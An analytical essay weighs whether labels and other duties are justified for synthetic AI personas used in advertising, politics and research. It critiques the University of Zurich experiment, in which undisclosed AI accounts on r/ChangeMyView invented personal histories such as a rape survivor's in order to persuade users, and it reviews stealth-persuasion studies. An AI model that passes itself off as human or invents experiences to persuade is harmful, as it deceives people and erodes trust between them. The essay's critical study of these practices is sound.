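Fennimore could cut every false claim from Karen Miller's script, so that Karen herself is the only false thing left in her videos. Nobody recognizes her as a particular real woman, the trial result is correct, and the cream works. New York still requires a label, and so does the EU on the Commission's reading. A legislator deciding whether such rules are worth having needs a reason other than a stolen face or a false claim about the cream. The usual reasons are misplaced trust, the listener's autonomy, trust in real people, and performers' jobs, but not all of them justify requiring a label.

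### Misplaced trust and one-sided attachment

*Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI systems that imitate particular people, points out that in everyday conversation people assume others are who they claim to be. The assumption usually works because a human speaker has something to lose. A woman who recommends a cream to her neighbors has to face them if it gives them blisters. A synthetic persona like Karen faces no such consequence, so people who trust her in the same way lack that safeguard.

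A visible character may also persuade better than plain text. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who talked with an embodied AI avatar about sustainable consumption changed their product choices more than people who used a text chatbot. Participants chose products on a screen and spent no money, so the effect on real sales could be smaller. The paper recommends that commercial avatars disclose their sponsor, their aim and their synthetic identity, but the experiment did not test whether disclosure helps.

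Followers can also grow fond of a persona. In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described this one-sided intimacy among radio and television audiences who felt they knew the hosts. Human celebrities don't know their fans either, so one-sidedness alone can't be what is wrong with a synthetic persona. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) also reports the view that the illusion need not be a problem if people know about it and enjoy it anyway. But a follower of Karen's gardening posts who writes to console her about the death of her invented dog has lost something, even if she never buys the cream, because she thinks a grieving woman will read the message.

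This ground is strongest where people can be hurt by acting on their trust. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) warns that a persona that pretends to share a user's experience in medical or mental-health settings can create undue trust and discourage people from seeking professional help. For example, a caller who thinks Karen once had the same rash may wait another month before seeing a doctor.

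### The listener's autonomy

Fennimore can wrong even a buyer who ends up happy with her purchase. On a view that goes back to Kant, deceiving someone to steer her decision is wrong because it bypasses her judgment, however well the decision turns out.

Recent persuasion research gives some support to this worry. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people held text conversations with either a human persuader or an AI, without being told which. Someone who doesn't know she is arguing with an AI that can out-persuade an expert cannot decide how guarded to be. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive. People apparently use that information, which is a reason to give it to them.

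Hiding the motive does not always accomplish much, though. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a custom-built chatbot. For some, it spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation, or roughly 1 percentage point against 21 on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up, and 40 percent of those assigned to the stealth chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned it.

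These users knew they were talking to a chatbot, so we can learn little from the experiment about chatbots that pretend to be human. Karen's phone agent also doesn't have to wait for the cream to come up, because everyone who calls wants to discuss it.

A strong version of the autonomy argument would condemn nearly all advertising, which relies on music, lighting and good-looking people to get around careful thought. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a speaker should not mislead people about whom they are dealing with if they would want to know the truth and could use it. Karen's shortened video violates this rule only slightly, since viewers know it is an advertisement. The phone call is more serious because a caller may describe an embarrassing symptom, or accept reassurance that she would have questioned from a machine.

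### Dennett's argument against counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) made the most sweeping case for a duty that does not depend on any individual victim. *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, his essay for *The Atlantic*, starts with counterfeit money. Societies punish counterfeiting severely because it makes everyone else doubt good notes as well as cheating the shopkeeper who accepts a bad one.

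AI now lets anybody make "counterfeit people" who pass for real online. Dennett's argument for treating them as dangerous goes roughly as follows:

1. People instinctively attribute beliefs and purposes to anything that talks sensibly. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and thought that even experts could hardly resist it.
2. Whoever controls convincing fakes can therefore capture people's attention and exploit their fears.
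3. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Citizens surrounded by fakes will either adopt the views that the fakes promote or stop paying attention.
4. Even if people learn to catch fakes, they will have to test their friends and relatives with trick questions, so real conversation suffers too.
5. The problem will grow, because people will copy the most effective fakes and those fakes will help to produce more.

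Dennett called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", in a passage quoted by Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*. He wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them along. He proposed that AI output carry a watermark, similar to the hidden patterns that stop scanners from copying banknotes, and that phones and computers warn users when they detect it. AI companies would be liable for misuse, and executives could go to prison. Dennett later described mass deployment as "social vandalism", according to a BBC article quoted in jmason.ie's *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2026).

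The philosopher John Danaher concluded in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* that the comparison with money is not really central to the argument. That seems right, because the claims about manipulation and democracy would stand without it. He also suggested that the fear may partly reflect a threat to people whose status depends on being good with words. This might explain a philosopher's alarm, but it doesn't show that the alarm is mistaken.

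The comparison fails in one important respect, because a sentence can be true and useful whoever produced it, while a forged banknote is worthless however well it is printed. A trial result is as useful when Karen announces it as when a human does, but "It cleared my rash" is worthless unless somebody had the rash. Dennett's argument is therefore much stronger against invented experience than against invented announcers.

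The argument is useful mainly because it accounts for accumulated harm. A million Karens might badly damage trust between strangers even though one barely affects it, just as one car barely affects a city's air. That is a reason for a general rule even if no single advertisement does measurable damage. Teaching people to spot fakes probably won't be enough. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) found that people who study language models or use chatbots every day were about as easy to fool as everyone else.

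But it does not follow that all synthetic personas should be banned. Play money is legal because nobody mistakes it for currency, and a clearly labeled persona likewise doesn't pass for a person. Dennett's watermark proposal points toward requiring labels and traceable records rather than banning personas like Lil Miquela.

### Performers' livelihoods

SAG-AFTRA's concern about lost jobs is reasonable and a good reason for labor policy, but it is a weak reason to require disclosure to audiences. Fennimore could label Karen prominently and still hire no one. The payments and limits on substitution that the union has bargained for protect work more directly. It would also be strange to require labels on synthetic presenters that replace actors but not on software that replaces the camera crew.

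### The case for leaving personas alone

Advertisers have long used actors to play satisfied customers, and company staff answered letters for decades as Betty Crocker, an invented character. Reason Foundation proposed limiting California's label to advertisements that present a synthetic performer as a real customer or professional. Advertisers already use words such as "dramatization" in that situation.

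This would be a sensible rule if the only concern were what people buy. It follows the distinction between Karen the announcer and Karen the customer, and it would exempt the blurred pedestrian at the bus stop. The appeal to history is less convincing, because Betty Crocker could not hold ten thousand different conversations at once, and General Mills getting away with her for decades is not evidence that she was harmless.

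Whether fraud law is enough depends on what people want the law to prevent. Fraud law covers lies that cause people to lose money, so it hardly applies if Karen's claims are all true. Someone who cares only about financial loss should accept that result, but someone worried about autonomy or general trust should not, because those harms aren't financial losses.

Fiction deserves more weight than either of these objections. Novelists invent narrators who swear that every word is true, and a law requiring a disclaimer on every page would be foolish. Readers consent to the pretense, which fits the scoping review's account of acceptable deception. Virtual influencers are sometimes less clear about the pretense. *Real Talk, Virtual Faces* (2026) describes audiences that know, infer or debate whether a persona is synthetic, and the debate can be part of the fun. Lil Miquela's creators kept people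 guessing for two years. A label from the first day would have spoiled that, which is a real loss, but the creators' claim to keep the secret weakens once they use the character to ask for money or votes.

### The University of Zurich experiment

In the best-documented case of AI personas deceiving people without selling anything, researchers ran the personas on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds.

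From November 2024 to March 2025, AI accounts joined these arguments without disclosing that they were AI. The team's unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains the procedure. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without recent knowledge, then randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system generated 16 candidate replies to each post, a model chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, usually about 15 minutes later.

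Personalized comments earned deltas 18 percent of the time, generic ones 17 percent and community-aligned ones 9 percent, compared with a human baseline of about 3 percent. According to the draft, no user ever suggested that AI might have written the comments.

Those figures warrant some caution. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the team discarded 583 of them (55 percent) because they were later deleted. Each AI comment was also the best of 16 attempts, whereas the human baseline included any direct reply. People award deltas partly out of courtesy, so a delta may not show a lasting change of mind. Guessing people's personal details, which was among the most criticized parts of the experiment, made almost no difference to the results.

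The invented histories caused the most anger. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments that moderators later released, and found that 42.9 percent adopted a first-person identity, 64.7 percent appealed to personal experience and only 3.9 percent cited formal credentials.

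The experiment had no condition in which the accounts avoided inventing a past or disclosed that they were AI. It therefore cannot show whether the fake survivors persuaded anyone an honest chatbot would not have persuaded.

In a statement reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that the study was important, that disclosure would have made it unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. They also said that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, which is true, but those people were asking for arguments from other humans.

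Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more worried about whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to humans. This is Dennett's fourth step on a small scale. The forum is a victim that consumer law does not recognize, since a forum can be damaged even if none of its members loses money.

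The team's prompt and its dealings with the university's ethics committee make the defense harder to accept. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt for guessing users' characteristics, in which the team falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent". The committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Search Engine Journal reports that, according to the moderators, the team later switched from the arguments the committee had considered to personalized ones without consulting it again.

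Researchers could also study the question without deceiving people on a live forum. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum. That method could not show how a live discussion would develop, but it did not require a false account of a rape.

The university at first issued the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to oppose publication, saying the project gave important insights and posed minimal risks. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologized and decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future studies.

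Responsibility remained hard to assign. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that responsibility lay with the researchers. Their draft had cited approval from the university's ethics committee. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but did not yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals. The moderators knew the researchers' names but withheld them from the public for privacy reasons, so the users never officially learned who had deceived them.

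### Personas that sell nothing

Suppose an association of steel importers invents Walt, a retired Ohio steelworker who posts videos against tariffs. Walt resembles no real person, quotes accurate trade statistics, and never asks viewers to buy anything.

American advertising law doesn't apply to Walt. *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (Protzmann, 2026) explains that New York's label law applies to commercial advertising, and California's has a similar limit. California's bot law also covers attempts to influence a vote, but Walt is probably not a bot if the association's staff post the videos themselves. The EU's rule on deep fakes is broader because it doesn't depend on a sale. If the association foresees that Europeans will watch, Walt probably needs a label under that rule.

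An American legislature that wanted to extend its label law to Walt would run into much stronger free-speech protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a member of a California water board had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made the lie a crime, although the main opinion distinguished lies told to obtain money or other valuable things. A law against Walt's invented career would look uncomfortably similar. Stewart and Littau (2026), in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, reviewed 20 states' laws on fake media showing political candidates and found that *Alvarez* gives false political speech strong protection. They consider mandatory labels the most effective rule likely to survive, according to First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?*

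Requiring Walt to name his sponsor could conflict with protections for anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Anonymity protects dissidents and people with vindictive employers, but it also protects the steel importers, who have much less to fear and a strong commercial reason to hide.

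### Comparing the duties

| Duty | What it prevents | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the persona | The belief that a human is speaking | Some sales, and the mystery in some fiction | Hidden sponsors, and viewers who overlook the label |
| Claim no experience or credentials | Authority borrowed from a life nobody lived | Persuasive scripts, and fiction if the rule is too broad | Personas that merely look human |
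| Answer truthfully when asked | Lies to people who already suspect | Very little | People with no suspicion, and videos, which nobody can question |
| Name the principal | Hidden motives | Anonymity, which some political speakers need | The belief that the persona is human |
| Keep records that trace the operator | Escape from liability | Storage, and exposure of dissidents if records leak | The deception itself, and operators who lie |
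| Observe stricter rules for health, finance, children and companionship | Reliance where mistakes hurt most | Some useful services, and disputes about where each field ends | Politics |
| Do not deploy at all | Every harm from personas, if operators obey | Every benefit, including fiction | Operators who ignore the law |

The four cases call for different combinations.

| Case | Does advertising law reach it? | What else applies | Duties that seem justified |
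|---|---|---|---|
| An openly fictional influencer, such as Lil Miquela today | Only when it promotes something | EU label rule, perhaps in its lighter form | Label the profile and sales posts, name sponsors, answer truthfully |
| Karen Miller | Yes | EU rules on labels and conversations | Every duty except the ban |
| Walt | No, in the United States | EU label rule | Label him, answer truthfully, keep records |
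| The Zurich accounts | No | Reddit's rules, research ethics and data protection law | Do not deploy without the community's consent |

The duty to answer truthfully when asked is the easiest to defend. It places almost no burden on an honest operator, and it respects a listener's evident wish to know. Even an openly fictional influencer can say that she is computer-generated without ruining the story. But the duty would have made no difference in the Zurich experiment if, as the draft says, nobody asked, so it works only in addition to a label.

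A workable ban on invented experience would cover only experience that the audience is likely to take as real and rely on. Lil Miquela could still describe a bad breakup, because her followers know that it didn't happen, but Karen could not describe a rash. A ban on false credentials alone would be easier to define, but it would have affected only about one in 25 of the Zurich comments, because the accounts mostly claimed personal experience. A ban on adopted identities would still not have covered 57 percent of the comments, and readers would have continued to think that a person wrote them.

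Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules are not enough, and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems build credibility. The comments they studied cited outside sources and disagreed with people far more often than human comments usually do. Their concern is reasonable, but a label would have made the fake survivors absurd, because readers would have known that an AI could not have lived through what it described. The comments would still have been forceful and cited studies, but many people argue that way too. Having the government audit rhetoric seems more dangerous in politics than the rhetoric itself.

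For Walt, the sponsor's name is probably more useful to viewers than a label saying he is synthetic. Someone who sees only the label may still think a group of steelworkers made him. But *McIntyre* makes it legally risky to require public naming. A possible compromise is to require the association to keep private records proving that it runs Walt and to produce them under a court order. Viewers would not learn the association's name, but it could be held to account if it used Walt to defame a rival or break election law. A hobbyist who animates a talking steelworker should not have to keep records, so the duty should depend on spending or audience size.

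Stricter rules make sense where people cannot easily check what a persona tells them, or where their attachment to it persuades them. Karen's phone agent falls under health, so besides repeating its notice and offering a human, it should never discourage a caller from seeing a doctor. In finance, an invented retiree who praises an annuity could cost a buyer her savings before she discovers any problem. Companionship is harder to regulate, because a label may not weaken an attachment that has already formed. A companion that sells things to lonely users should at least have to keep the selling separate from the friendship. An outright ban on sales personas is most justified for children, since a six-year-old can repeat that a persona is AI and still want to please it.

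Elsewhere a ban is out of proportion to the harm. Fennimore's labeled announcer leaves buyers with accurate information and a way to reach a person. The Zurich accounts differ because the study depended on deception, so labeling them would have ended it. The people they argued with had joined a forum that prohibited undisclosed AI. Researchers who think a question is important enough to justify deception can recruit volunteers who agree in advance that some of their discussion partners may be machines. The volunteers would be more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users, and the results would be less realistic, but researchers should accept that limitation rather than deceive people who never agreed to take part.
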